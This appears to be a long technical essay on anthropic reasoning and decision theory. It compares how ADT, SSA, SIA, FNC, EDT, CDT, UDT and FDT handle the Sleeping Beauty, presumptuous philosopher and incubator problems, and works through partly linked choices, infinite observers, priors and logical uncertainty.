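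The philosophers' bets under ADT depend on their values. A total utilitarian accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion philosophers win if the larger universe is real. Armstrong considers this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with huge stakes and tiny probabilities. A selfish philosopher gains from only one winning bet, so in Armstrong's analysis he bets at even odds.

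That answer applies only to the psychologically selfish philosopher, who cares about whoever occupies his position in the smaller universe. If he is instead physically selfish, and the smaller universe's only philosopher is equally likely to be any of the trillion trillion who would exist in the larger one, he has almost no chance of existing in the smaller universe. He doesn't care what happens there if he doesn't exist, so he bets at a trillion trillion to one, like the altruist.

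The philosophers also respond differently to evidence. Suppose an experiment that is wrong one time in a million indicates the smaller universe. The psychologically selfish philosopher now bets on the smaller universe at a million to one, as most scientists would. The total utilitarian still bets on the larger universe, at a million trillion to one, because a trillion trillion bets would win if the experiment were wrong. ADT removes the presumptuous belief, but the total utilitarian still bets as someone with that belief would.

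Whether this is troubling depends partly on what the agent wants the bet to achieve. In Dai's version, with its one-dollar experiment and exploding power plant, a total utilitarian has to weigh a vast number of saved dollars against a death. If physicists make up the same share of the population in both universes, an average utilitarian weighs one dollar per physicist in the larger universe against one death per physicist in the smaller one, so she pays the dollar.

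### More crowded or just bigger

Neal argues that we should judge the philosopher differently depending on whether one theory implies more observers because it predicts that life is more common in a universe of the same size or because it predicts a larger universe.

He illustrates the question of how common life is with Marochnik's 1983 theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains a hundredth of the stars, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. If the theories are otherwise equally plausible and you don't know where the Sun is, SIA favours the rival at 100 to 1. Astronomers then find that the Sun lies in the zone. This is certain under Marochnik's theory and has a chance of 1/100 under the rival, so the odds return to even. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA starts at even odds and ends up favouring Marochnik's theory at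 100 to 1.

To decide between them, Neal imagines that a few intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of every star. Their existence doesn't depend on planets, so they can treat life on Earth as ordinary evidence. When they learn that the Sun has an inhabited planet, their odds become 100 to 1 against Marochnik, because a star chosen without regard to its planets would probably lie outside the zone. When they learn that the Sun is inside it, their odds return to even. Neal compares this to finding a species of fish in an acidic lake, which doesn't show whether the species also lives in other lakes. We have the same evidence as the star-beings, so he thinks we should agree with them.

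Neal acknowledges that halfers can restore the agreement by including the star-beings in everyone's reference class. But the star-beings must then favour Marochnik's theory before they observe anything, simply because the theory makes them a larger share of all observers.

Bets under ADT follow the same pattern. Under both theories, the same number of people know that the Sun lies in the zone, so a total utilitarian with this knowledge bets at even odds. If each of these people wins a pound, the average over all observers rises by a pound under Marochnik's theory and by a penny under its rival, so an average utilitarian bets on Marochnik's theory at 100 to 1.

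Star-beings don't help when the theories disagree about the size of the universe, because a larger universe also contains more star-beings. If one theory predicts a trillion times as many galaxies as another, the star-beings face the same problem as the philosopher. Neal feels that favoring the larger universe by a trillion to one is unreasonable here, but he doesn't think the case refutes SIA, because he doubts that anyone knows what the starting probabilities should have been.

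### When no two observers are exactly alike

Neal's own rule for belief, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), doesn't use a reference class. You condition on the fact that somebody exists with all of your memories, even the most trivial, but not on the fact that this person is you.

Neal uses an imaginary experiment to show that the trivial memories matter. The experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, and you consider each number equally likely. Every subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody having recorded that sequence, 20 subjects become about 7.4 times as likely as one. But you also know that the person who recorded it has your age, your hair colour and your opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject is so unlikely to match this description that a match is almost exactly 20 times as likely with 20 subjects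 as with one.

Neal applies this to Beauty, whose experiences on Monday and Tuesday are never exactly alike. For example, a fly on the wall might crawl upwards on one day and downwards on the other. She wakes twice if the coin lands tails, which doubles the chance that somebody will have exactly her current experience, so she should give heads a probability of 1/3.

His rule is the same as SSA with the minimal reference class, and whether it makes Beauty a halfer or a thirder depends on the fly. Suppose that at each waking she notices one of *k* equally likely details, independently of the other waking. The chance that the detail she noticed occurs in at least one waking is 1/*k* on heads and 2/*k* − 1/*k*² on tails, so her probability for heads is 1/(3 − 1/*k*).

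| Equally likely details | Probability of heads | Price under EDT | Price under ADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exact copies) | 0.500 | 67p | 67p |
| 2 | 0.400 | 75p | 67p |
| 10 | 0.345 | 79p | 67p |
| 1,000 | 0.333 | 80p | 67p |

The EDT column is for a Beauty who still treats the other waking's purchase as linked to hers, whatever the fly does there. With exact copies, she is an evidential halfer and pays the price she would have chosen on Sunday, but with a thousand possible details, she is an evidential thirder and overpays. The ADT column is for a total utilitarian, who can see on Sunday that the fly has nothing to do with the coin, so she plans to buy below 67p wherever it crawls.

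This supports ADT more strongly than the original problem does, because evidential halving gives the right price only if the copies are perfect, which is unrealistic. But Beauty can no longer rely on the copies being identical, so her plan has to cover every detail she might notice, and she has to be confident that no such detail will change her decision.

In another of Neal's cases, nobody loses memories. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports, and both want a child by him. He tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he has a child with each of them. If it lands heads, he has one child, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. If you are a child of this sailor and don't know the order of the ports, your chance of having been born was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. You should therefore be 1/3 confident that you are his only child. Your mother, who would have existed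 anyway, reaches the same answer from the same evidence.

The thirder's update looks ordinary here. But suppose the sailor's children can buy Beauty's coupon, care equally about each other and expect to choose alike. An evidential reasoner who has updated will then count the half-sibling's purchase as well and pay up to 80p, whereas someone planning before the toss would pay at most 67p. Neal's case makes 1/3 much easier to accept as a belief, but it doesn't clarify how to combine that belief with linked choices.

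FNC gives these results only if the universe is small enough that nobody else is likely to have exactly your memories. Neal thinks the universe would have to be unimaginably large for this condition to fail. If each of your 100 billion neurons stored one bit, there would be about 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> possible sets of memories. Neal estimates that the observable universe could have held at most about 10<sup>42</sup> observers, even if every star had an inhabited planet.

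Tomasik points out in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that many physicists take much larger universes seriously. In a big enough universe, somebody has your exact memories whatever the laws of physics are, if only through a chance arrangement of matter. FNC then leaves you with your starting probabilities, as the minimal class did in Christiano's calculator example. FNC also raises the probability that you live in such a universe, since it favours larger universes until somebody with your exact memories is nearly certain to exist.

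Before he adopted ADT, Tomasik suggested that an altruist in this position should still act as if the universe were huge, because her copies could do more good together if it were. A total utilitarian using ADT also bets on the larger universe, and neither agent needs to believe that it is more likely.

### Infinitely many observers

Armstrong says that SSA and SIA both break down if the universe contains infinitely many observers, and that SIA fails even if only the expected number is infinite. He claims that ADT works exactly as before if the agents' utilities are bounded or if the agents have finitely many options. He gives no proof, and having finitely many options is not enough without a further condition.

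The problem can arise even when the number of wakings is always finite. Suppose tails brings two wakings with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds one to the expected number of wakings, which is therefore infinite. A thirder can't assign probabilities to these wakings, because their weights have an infinite sum and can't be rescaled to add up to one. A total utilitarian can still decide to buy a coupon at any price below £1, because her expected gain is infinite. But she can't use expected gain to choose between paying 10p and paying 90p, because it is infinite either way.

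She can avoid this problem by comparing the two options waking by waking, since the cheaper coupon leaves her 80p better off at every waking. That method fails when some people gain and others lose. If infinitely many laboratories each run Beauty's experiment with their own coin, and every Beauty buys at 60p, then infinitely many of them lose 60p and infinitely many gain 40p. The total gain from buying is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Having finitely many options doesn't prevent this, since each Beauty has only two.

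Averaging doesn't help either, because the result depends on the order in which she counts the wakings. If she goes through the laboratories one after another, there are two tails wakings for every heads waking in the long run, and the average gain is (2 × 40 − 60)/3, or about 6.7p. If she alternates tails and heads wakings instead, she still reaches every waking eventually, but the average is a loss of 10p. She would buy using the first order, much as a thirder would, and refuse using the second, much as a halfer would. Nothing in the description of the universe makes either order the right one.

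If an agent has finitely many options and each has a well-defined expected utility, one of them is best. With infinitely many options there might be no best one, as when she can name any sum of money to receive. Armstrong's condition solves that problem, but the laboratories raise a different one.

Bounded utility is a better safeguard. An agent whose utility has a ceiling has a finite expected utility, as long as her utility in each world is defined. But if her utility approaches the ceiling as the total grows, she values infinitely many gains of a penny as much as infinitely many gains of a pound. A ceiling also doesn't help when the total is undefined, as in the laboratories. Armstrong's claim is most convincing for agents who don't add up gains across people, such as someone devoted to a cause that either succeeds or fails, or a psychologically selfish person who counts only one gain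 or loss in each world.

Neal is wary of such cases for a more general reason. If everything is bound to happen somewhere, he asks, why should anyone strive for a good outcome here? He suspects that taking infinite universes seriously would mean revising much of our ordinary thinking about ethics and decisions, not only our views about anthropics.

### Where the outside probabilities come from

Nobody has tossed a fair coin to choose the universe, so the cosmological versions of these problems need a prior from somewhere else.

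Neal doubts that we have a good source of prior probabilities for theories of the universe. We can make sensible guesses about where eels spawn because we know about other fish and ocean currents, and because natural selection has presumably given us useful expectations about things on Earth. But there is no reason it would have given us useful expectations about the shape of space. Suppose one theory says the universe is a sphere, and another says it is a doughnut-shaped space with a trillion times the volume. Neal thinks that giving the two theories equal probability, though it seems fair, is as arbitrary as favouring the sphere at a trillion to one.

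Ken Olum proposed the second of these, which reduces a theory's prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it predicts. This cancels SIA's preference for large universes. Under ADT, this reduction would make the total utilitarian philosopher bet at even odds, while the average utilitarian would bet heavily on the smaller universe. Neal adds that a supporter of the sphere could also match the doughnut by claiming that there are a trillion separate spheres. This claim would be inelegant, but that is a minor fault compared with odds of a trillion to one.

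How someone divides up the possibilities can matter just as much. Suppose there are a thousand planets, and you give equal probability to two theories, one with life on every planet and the other with life on exactly one, chosen at random. Finding life on your own planet then favours the first theory by 1,000 to 1. If you instead give each planet an independent 1/2 chance of having life, finding life on yours raises the expected number of inhabited planets from 500 to 500.5. The observation and the updating rule are the same in both cases, so the presumptuous conclusion in the first comes from the prior.

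Some people hope to find an objective prior in the universal distribution, which gives more weight to whatever a shorter computer program can generate. Each extra bit in the program halves the weight. If they also apply these weights to positions within a world, the sums can stay finite even with infinitely many observers.

In a simplified coupon problem, a person exists only in Room 1 on heads, while on tails there is a person in every room of an infinite row. Room 1 has a weight of 1/2, Room 2 a weight of 1/4, Room 3 a weight of 1/8 and so on. The heads world then has a total weight of 1/2 and the tails world a total weight of 1, so someone who adds up weighted gains will pay up to 67p for the coupon. If the weights instead start at 0.9 and fall by a factor of ten from room to room, the price is 53p. Under the first set of weights, the person in Room 20 counts for only about a millionth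 of a person. It is hard to see why her room number should matter so much, other than to make the sum finite.

Dai once took this approach himself, and *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (Dai 2007) explains why he gave it up. The length of a program depends on which universal computer runs it, and there are infinitely many to choose from, with no obvious reason to prefer one. Computation also covers only a small part of mathematics, and if we can't be sure that the rest doesn't exist, we need a distribution that gives it some weight. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in a formal set theory, but then he had to choose a set theory, and he could still describe devices that it might leave out. He worried that an AI built around the universal distribution would never believe in anything non-computable, whatever it observed.

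Dai concluded that nobody needs an objective measure. An agent's decisions depend on how much weight she gives to the outcomes they affect. Dai proposed interpreting these weights as how much she cares about each outcome, so they can differ from person to person.

This fits well with his later view that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, but it weakens one of ADT's attractions. Armstrong set out to use only what every observer agrees on, and halfers and thirders do agree about the coin. But two total utilitarians who disagree about the doughnut and the sphere may bet in opposite ways, even with the same evidence and ethics. They also can't always link their decisions, because "we decide alike" isn't self-confirming if their priors lead them to different choices.

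### Possibilities that nobody had thought of

A prior can also leave out the truth. An agent who plans by a fixed prior, as UDT requires, then has no instructions for a possibility she never considered. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, examines what she should do when that possibility occurs to her. They were thinking of AI systems that might commit too early, but the problem affects anyone who makes a binding plan.

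The example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but can foresee how she will respond. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. Alice commits to daring no matter what he does, expecting him to foresee this and swerve. He dares anyway. She had not considered until then that some predictors might be crazy and dare regardless.

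A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy predictors, and follows the plan that would have been best by that prior. If that prior gives crazy predictors probability *c*, always daring was worth −10*c* and swerving when he dares was worth −1, so she swerves if *c* is more than 1/10.

This makes her vulnerable to a sane predictor. He can foresee that daring will make her think of crazy predictors, so he dares, and she swerves. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can always avoid this kind of exploitation while following the plan that is best by her revised prior. They prefer the open-minded agent, even though others can sometimes exploit her. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that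 the agent gives up no expected value by the prior she now thinks she should have had.

Beauty can face the same problem without an opponent. Suppose she plans on Sunday to pay up to 67p, but when she wakes she notices a fault in the equipment that could have turned two tails wakings into a hundred. The fault was there before the toss, and she would have noticed it at any waking. If she thinks she should have assigned a 10 per cent chance to the fault having this effect, an open-minded Beauty who is a total utilitarian will now pay up to 92p. Her limit rises because she has corrected the list of possible worlds she used on Sunday, not because she has updated on being awake.

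She still has to decide how to change her probabilities to include the new world. The fault has no effect on the coin, so heads should stay at 1/2, while "tails, with two wakings" falls to 45 per cent and "tails, with a hundred wakings" gets 5 per cent. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism gets this wrong, because it keeps the ratio between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. Beauty's old possibilities were "heads, with one waking" and "tails, with two wakings", each with a probability of 1/2, so the rule would keep them equal and heads would fall below 1/2. Macé and colleagues report a similar objection from Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson, who argue that a new possibility can be relevant to the relative probabilities of the old ones.

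## When the agent does not know its own algorithm or who shares it

Beauty could know every possible world and its probability and still not know how many coupons she is deciding to buy. On tails, her choice determines two purchases only if she chooses the same way at both wakings. In the original problem she is certain to do so, but she may not if the two wakings are merely similar. Armstrong considers linkings that are "likely but not certain" the obvious extension of his theory, but leaves them out of his paper because they bring back the problem of negotiation.

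### Partly linked purchases

Suppose you are one of the incubator's two possible people, and the other is similar to you but not identical. Let *c*, which measures how closely your choices are linked, be the probability that she buys if you buy, minus the probability that she buys if you refuse. For exact copies *c* is 1, and for people whose choices are unrelated it is 0. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what you do 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, which gives a *c* of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

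The prices that follow are not in Armstrong's paper. They come from extending his sums to values of *c* below 1. Take a total utilitarian who treats heads and tails as equally likely after finding that she exists. Compared with refusing, buying at price *x* has these effects:

- On heads she is alone, and she loses *x*.
- On tails her own purchase gains 1 − *x*. It also makes the other purchase more likely by *c*, which is worth another *c*(1 − *x*).

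She is indifferent when (1 + *c*)(1 − *x*) = *x*, so her price is (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*). If she accepts SIA, she gives tails twice the weight of heads, so she is indifferent when 2(1 + *c*)(1 − *x*) = *x*, and her price is (2 + 2*c*)/(3 + 2*c*).

| Link, *c* | Price without updating | Price with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 0.5 | £0.60 | £0.75 |
| 1 | £0.67 | £0.80 |

The top row gives the prices of the causal halfer and the causal thirder, who ignore the other purchase. The bottom row gives the prices of the evidential halfer and the evidential thirder, who count it in full. The evidential halfer's price matched the best plan when the copies were exact, but it no longer does. With *c* at 0.5, she refuses the coupon at 63p, although the average gain would be 5.5p if everyone bought at that price. The evidential thirder buys at 70p, although the average loss would be 5p if everyone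 did so.

If she is unsure how strong the link is, only its average strength matters. An evidential halfer who thinks the other person is equally likely to be an exact copy or an unrelated stranger will use a *c* of 0.5 and pay 60p.

### The world where only the other person exists

The two possible people are again Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. There is a 1/4 chance that the coin lands heads and only Sleeping Beauty exists, a 1/4 chance that it lands heads and only Snow White exists, and a 1/2 chance that it lands tails and both exist. Both calculations leave out the world in which only Snow White exists, because Sleeping Beauty knows that she herself exists.

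A total utilitarian planning from outside would keep that world, since Snow White's losses matter to her as much as her own. If Sleeping Beauty's being a buyer makes Snow White more likely by *c* to be one too, it costs *cx* there. The expected gain is then

1/4 × (−*x*) + 1/4 × (−*cx*) + 1/2 × (1 + *c*)(1 − *x*) = (1 + *c*)(1/2 − 3*x*/4).

For any *c* other than −1, this is zero only when *x* is 2/3. (When *c* is −1, Snow White always does the opposite of Sleeping Beauty, whose choice then makes no difference to the total.) A weaker link reduces the expected gain on tails and the expected loss on heads in the same proportion, so Sleeping Beauty can find the right price without knowing how similar Snow White is to her.

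Armstrong's text supports this second calculation. In his table, the total utilitarian pays *x* in both heads worlds, each of which has probability 1/4, and an ADT agent uses the outside probabilities of all the worlds. But the table assumes that everyone buys, so it doesn't show how he would treat a weaker link between agents' decisions.

The cancellation also requires the link to be equally strong on heads and on tails. Suppose the machine builds two exact copies on tails, but on heads it builds Snow White to an unrelated design. Sleeping Beauty's choice then determines one purchase in a world with probability 1/4 and two in a world with probability 1/2, so her price is 80p, which is the evidential thirder's price and is correct for this machine. If the machine instead used a shared design on heads and unrelated designs on tails, the price would be 50p. She therefore needs to know whether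 the strength of the link varies with the coin, but not how strong it is.

For agents with conflicting interests, the strength of the link matters even if they count every world. The psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty shares Snow White's loss on heads but not her gain on tails, so her price is 2/(3 + *c*), where *c* is the strength of the link. It falls from 67p with no link to 57p at *c* = 0.5 and 50p with exact copies. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with someone who matches your choice 90 per cent of the time. In their example, each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player gets nothing. At these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected value only if the match rate exceeds 75 per cent, which is equivalent to *c* exceeding 0.5.

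### The same choice on different evidence

An evidential halfer's choices match the best plan when the agents who choose as she does are exactly those who share her evidence. Conitzer showed that her choices can depart from that plan when agents with different evidence choose alike.

In his example, Beauty wakes on Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. Another decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Beauty can see the colour of her room but doesn't know what day it is.

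On Sunday a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is not grey. He never offers a bet in a grey room.

| Rooms | Probability | Sunday bet | Bets in the rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, then grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, then black | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
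| Black, then white | 1/4 | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black, then grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |

If she accepts every bet, she loses 2 for certain. The Sunday bet is worth 1 on average, so she accepts it. Three of the four sequences include a white room, and each of those includes it once. If she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders therefore agree that each of the three has a probability of 1/3. In two of them, Tuesday's room is not grey.

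If she follows CDT, she values the bet in front of her at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and refuses it. If she follows EDT, she reasons that the colour makes no difference to the decision, so accepting in the white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in the black one. She therefore expects to win 9 twice if Tuesday's room is not grey, values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = +4, and accepts. She accepts in a black room for the same reason.

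On Sunday, she would calculate that accepting the bets in the rooms loses 3 on average. In the white room, she has ruled out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which betting in a black room loses money, so she counts her wins in black rooms but not her losses there. If she included that sequence in her calculation, she would refuse, however closely her choices in the two rooms were linked.

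Briggs had proved that evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Conitzer suggests that a causal thirder would explain why this assumption matters by saying that the evidential halfer makes two mistakes, which cancel out in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. She counts a payoff once for every waking that resembles hers, and she doesn't give a world extra weight for each waking she can't distinguish from hers. When wakings resemble each other but are distinguishable, she makes only the first mistake.

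An evidential reasoner could try to avoid the problem by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choices in black rooms. Conitzer admits that this could be reasonable if a brain scan had shown that she uses separate parts of her brain to decide in the two kinds of room. But he can also stipulate a scan showing that colour has no influence on her decisions, and her theory fails if it leads to bad decisions even in that case. He thinks it is natural to assume that her choices are linked even without a scan. If we saw Kim treat somebody on her left kindly, we would expect her to be kind to people on her right.

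The link does not have to be perfect either. Conitzer notes that the Dutch book still works if Beauty is only 99 per cent confident about what she would do in the other room. A much weaker link is also enough. For a link of strength *c*, she values the bet at 2/3 × 9(1 + *c*) − 1/3 × 24 = 6*c* − 2, so she accepts whenever *c* is above 1/3.

A halfer could also avoid the loss by leaving grey rooms out of her reference class. "White, then grey" would contain only one waking in the class, so its probability after she sees white would rise to 1/2. The bet would be worth 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3, the same as on Sunday. Conitzer finds this exclusion hard to justify, because the only reason to treat grey rooms differently is that the bookie offers no bets in them, and a person's beliefs shouldn't depend on that.

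The problem also arises without forgetting. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account. There is a 1/4 chance that only the first wakes, a 1/4 chance that only the second does, and a 1/2 chance that both do. They split the Sunday bet, and whoever wakes gets the other bet. Each reasons as Beauty did in the white room, and together they are certain to lose 2. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this pair irrational, since rational people in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with a result that both dislike. But these women, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, want the same thing.

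### The same evidence with different choices

DiGiovanni's red-jacket case, from the appendix to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, separates evidence from choice in the other direction. One of ten people gets a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Judged before the toss, a plan to accept a bet that wins $(1 + *C*) on heads and loses $1 on tails is a bad deal if *C* is below 9.

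The people in red jackets have the same evidence, know that they all deliberate in the same way, and have the same views on who should get the money. DiGiovanni argues that they still can't be certain of deciding alike, because unconscious factors might lead one of them to accept and another to refuse. He doesn't know of a peer-reviewed example in which agents with the same evidence choose differently, though he finds it plausible that such cases exist.

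Suppose your accepting raises each of the other nine's probability of accepting by *c*. Accepting then costs the group an expected 1 + 9*c* dollars on tails. If you use the minimal reference class, you accept when 1 + *C* is greater than 1 + 9*c*. If you use SIA, tails has ten times the weight of heads, so you accept when 1 + *C* is greater than 10(1 + 9*c*). The table's last column is for someone who also counts the nine heads worlds in which somebody else has the only jacket.

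| Link, *c* | Minimal class accepts above | SIA accepts above | Counting every world accepts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* = 0 | *C* = 9 | *C* = 9 |
| 0.5 | *C* = 4.5 | *C* = 54 | *C* = 9 |
| 1 | *C* = 9 | *C* = 99 | *C* = 9 |

The minimal class was supposed to stop an evidential reasoner from counting the other people twice, but when the link is weak, she fails to count them even once. DiGiovanni argues that people who choose a rule for belief by whether it matches the best plan have no general reason to prefer the minimal class. He doesn't conclude that anyone should reject it.

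In the final column, *c* cancels as it did in the incubator. If you are someone who accepts, the gain on heads is 1 + *C* when you have the jacket and averages *c*(1 + *C*) when somebody else does. Averaged over the ten equally likely wearers, the gain is (1 + 9*c*)(1 + *C*)/10. The loss on tails is 1 + 9*c*, so the gain and the loss share the factor 1 + 9*c*.

A causal thirder also gets the right answer in the incubator, the coloured rooms and the red jackets, without any opinion about who shares her algorithm. Once *c* has cancelled, the sum over every world differs from hers only in scale. She loses this considerable advantage when the payoff from one person's choice depends on what the others choose. In Psy-Kosh's charity problem, for example, she can settle on the worse plan.

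### Four levels of difficulty

If Sleeping Beauty counts every world, she must ask what her being a buyer implies about a world where she never exists. "If I buy" must then refer to something she and Snow White have in common, such as an algorithm, and not only to her hand reaching for the coupon. But she may not know what that algorithm is or what it recommends.

In the comments on *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*, the researcher who sorted the problems facing UDT into four levels placed this difficulty above the one that Armstrong had addressed:

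1. Indexical uncertainty is not knowing which copy you are. Researchers can redraw such a problem as a game with one player who can't tell some of her positions apart. Psy-Kosh's problem belongs here, as do the problems Armstrong solves.
2. Cartesian uncertainty arises when nobody has marked the agent's copies in the world. The agent must find them before it can draw the game. Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma between identical players are examples.
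3. Logical uncertainty arises when the agent lacks the computing power to find its copies exactly, and has to rely on approximations.
4. At the level of full game theory, other powerful agents are reasoning about the agent at the same time.

He thought researchers had definitively solved the two lowest levels and were making progress on logical uncertainty. Another commenter doubted they would find much that was "clean" at the game theory level.

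Calling Cartesian uncertainty "solved" overstates the progress. Some of the models he had in mind use a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. Soares and Fallenstein found that even with such a device, the version of UDT that searches for proofs can give bad advice. Suppose it has to find the best output for a program that always outputs "low", when "high" would be best and "medium" second best. It can prove that the program never outputs "medium". In logic, anything follows from a falsehood, so it can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", the best possible outcome follows. It may therefore recommend "medium".

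They report a proof by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that this mistake can't happen when the procedure evaluates itself. If the procedure proved that it would never choose some option, it would also prove that the option led to the best outcome, and so would choose it. That is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. This result applies only when the procedure is choosing for itself, and the procedure still needs the oracle.

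### Knowing the code without knowing the answer

A program's output follows from its code, but working out the output takes time. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program will output. Standard probability theory cannot represent this ignorance, because it gives probability 1 to every logical consequence of anything certain. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, lists combining logic with probability as a major open problem.

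Sleeping Beauty would be in this position if she had read Snow White's code and her own but had no time to run either. The two programs' outputs are already fixed, so her value for *c* would reflect her uncertainty about a mathematical fact.

Finishing the calculation can leave an evidential reasoner unable to compare buying with refusing, which requires probabilities conditional on each. Once she is certain that she will buy, refusing has a probability of zero, so calculating a probability conditional on refusing would require dividing by zero.

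*Embedded Agency* illustrates the resulting confusion with an agent that can take either a $5 or a $10 note and wants only money. The agent knows its own code and looks for a proof that if it takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

If the statement has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't correct the error, because the agent never takes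 the $10 and so never finds out what would have happened.

Even an agent who knows its code can't be sure that its hardware will follow it. *Embedded Agency* warns that adding a little of this uncertainty often doesn't help. An agent who would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits may keep turning left because it associates turning right with being damaged.

As an agent learns what her algorithm recommends, her own choice becomes weaker evidence of what others running it will choose. Suppose Sleeping Beauty and Snow White are each offered the coupon and run the same algorithm, but each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a glitch that reverses her choice. If Sleeping Beauty has no idea what the algorithm recommends, her choice is excellent evidence of what Snow White will do. But if she is almost certain that it recommends buying, refusing would suggest only that she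 had a glitch, and Snow White would probably still buy.

| Her probability that the algorithm recommends buying | Link, *c* | Evidential halfer's price | Price counting every world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 66p | 67p |
| 99% | 0.49 | 60p | 67p |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 50p | 67p |

An evidential halfer who is unsure whether she will buy the coupon wants to buy it at 55p. If she is nearly certain that she will buy, or that she will refuse, the link is weak, her limit falls to 50p, and she wants to refuse. If she expected to refuse, she turns down a good coupon because of that expectation, much as the agent in the example leaves the $10 on the table.

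The final column stays at 67p because any *c* above −1 cancels out. This result fails only if she becomes completely certain of her choice and rules out glitches, because *c* is then undefined.

An ADT agent is protected in a different way, because she adopts "we decide alike" as a premise instead of estimating it from the chance that she will refuse. Learning what she will do therefore doesn't weaken the premise. With the glitches, it is true about 98 per cent of the time, so it is one of the nearly certain linkings that Armstrong set aside.

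*Embedded Agency* also considers having the agent occasionally try each available action, so that it learns what each one leads to. This can work for an agent who faces similar choices many times. The people in the incubator choose once and have no past, so they have nothing to learn from.

### Supposing that the algorithm had said something else

FDT, which evaluates an act by supposing that the agent's algorithm returns it, doesn't need these conditional probabilities. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, recommended major revisions, and published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

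Schwarz observes that Yudkowsky and Soares assume an agent who is certain that she follows FDT and stays certain whatever she supposes. If FDT recommends buying, then to evaluate refusing she has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. Schwarz thinks the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation. Such agents are possible, even if they don't follow FDT, so her supposition would be false but not impossible.

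Schwarz gives several reasons to avoid impossible suppositions. In mathematics, people suppose falsehoods to derive contradictions from them. If FDT agents did the same, they could derive that refusing leads to any result they liked. If they tried to block such derivations, they would have to be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something the axioms rule out, and their degrees of belief would violate the rules of probability. Schwarz also asks whether FDT would still give the same answers in other problems if it gave a different answer in this one. If not, an agent might choose an act in this problem because of its advantages in another.

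He illustrates how far this can reach with a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that having them would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists whatever he decides. Defenders of FDT could accept this advice, as they accept paying in counterfactual mugging, but the example shows how much FDT's advice depends on who else the agent thinks follows FDT.

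Schwarz's alternative works well for the incubator's exact copies. Sleeping Beauty can suppose that the machine builds people who buy at a given price, and then that it builds people who refuse. Either could be true of some machine, and both apply in the world where only Snow White exists. Comparing them gives a total utilitarian's price of 67p. For people who are merely similar, supposing that Sleeping Beauty is the kind of person who buys doesn't determine whether Snow White is too, so *c* is needed again.

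The assumption of certainty also causes trouble for ADT. An ADT agent links her decision with "any agent that would do the same", so she must know that the other agent would do the same. People seldom know this about each other, and they may not know how they themselves decide. Someone who admires Armstrong's theory might still find that she decides by habit when a stranger offers her the coupon.

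### Which chooser am I?

If Sleeping Beauty doesn't yet know whether she will buy, she might describe this ignorance the same way she describes not knowing what day it is. Some agents buy and others refuse, and she can't tell which kind she has been all along until she finishes deliberating and chooses. On this proposal, every decision is an anthropic problem, because not knowing one's own choice is a kind of self-locating uncertainty.

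One objection is that the proposal mixes two points of view. From her own point of view, the agent already knows who she is and is free to buy or refuse. An observer could predict her choice as he would predict a machine's output, but for him the question of which person is "I" does not arise. Asking "Which of these choosers am I?" requires both the observer's list of choosers and the agent's own sense of "I".

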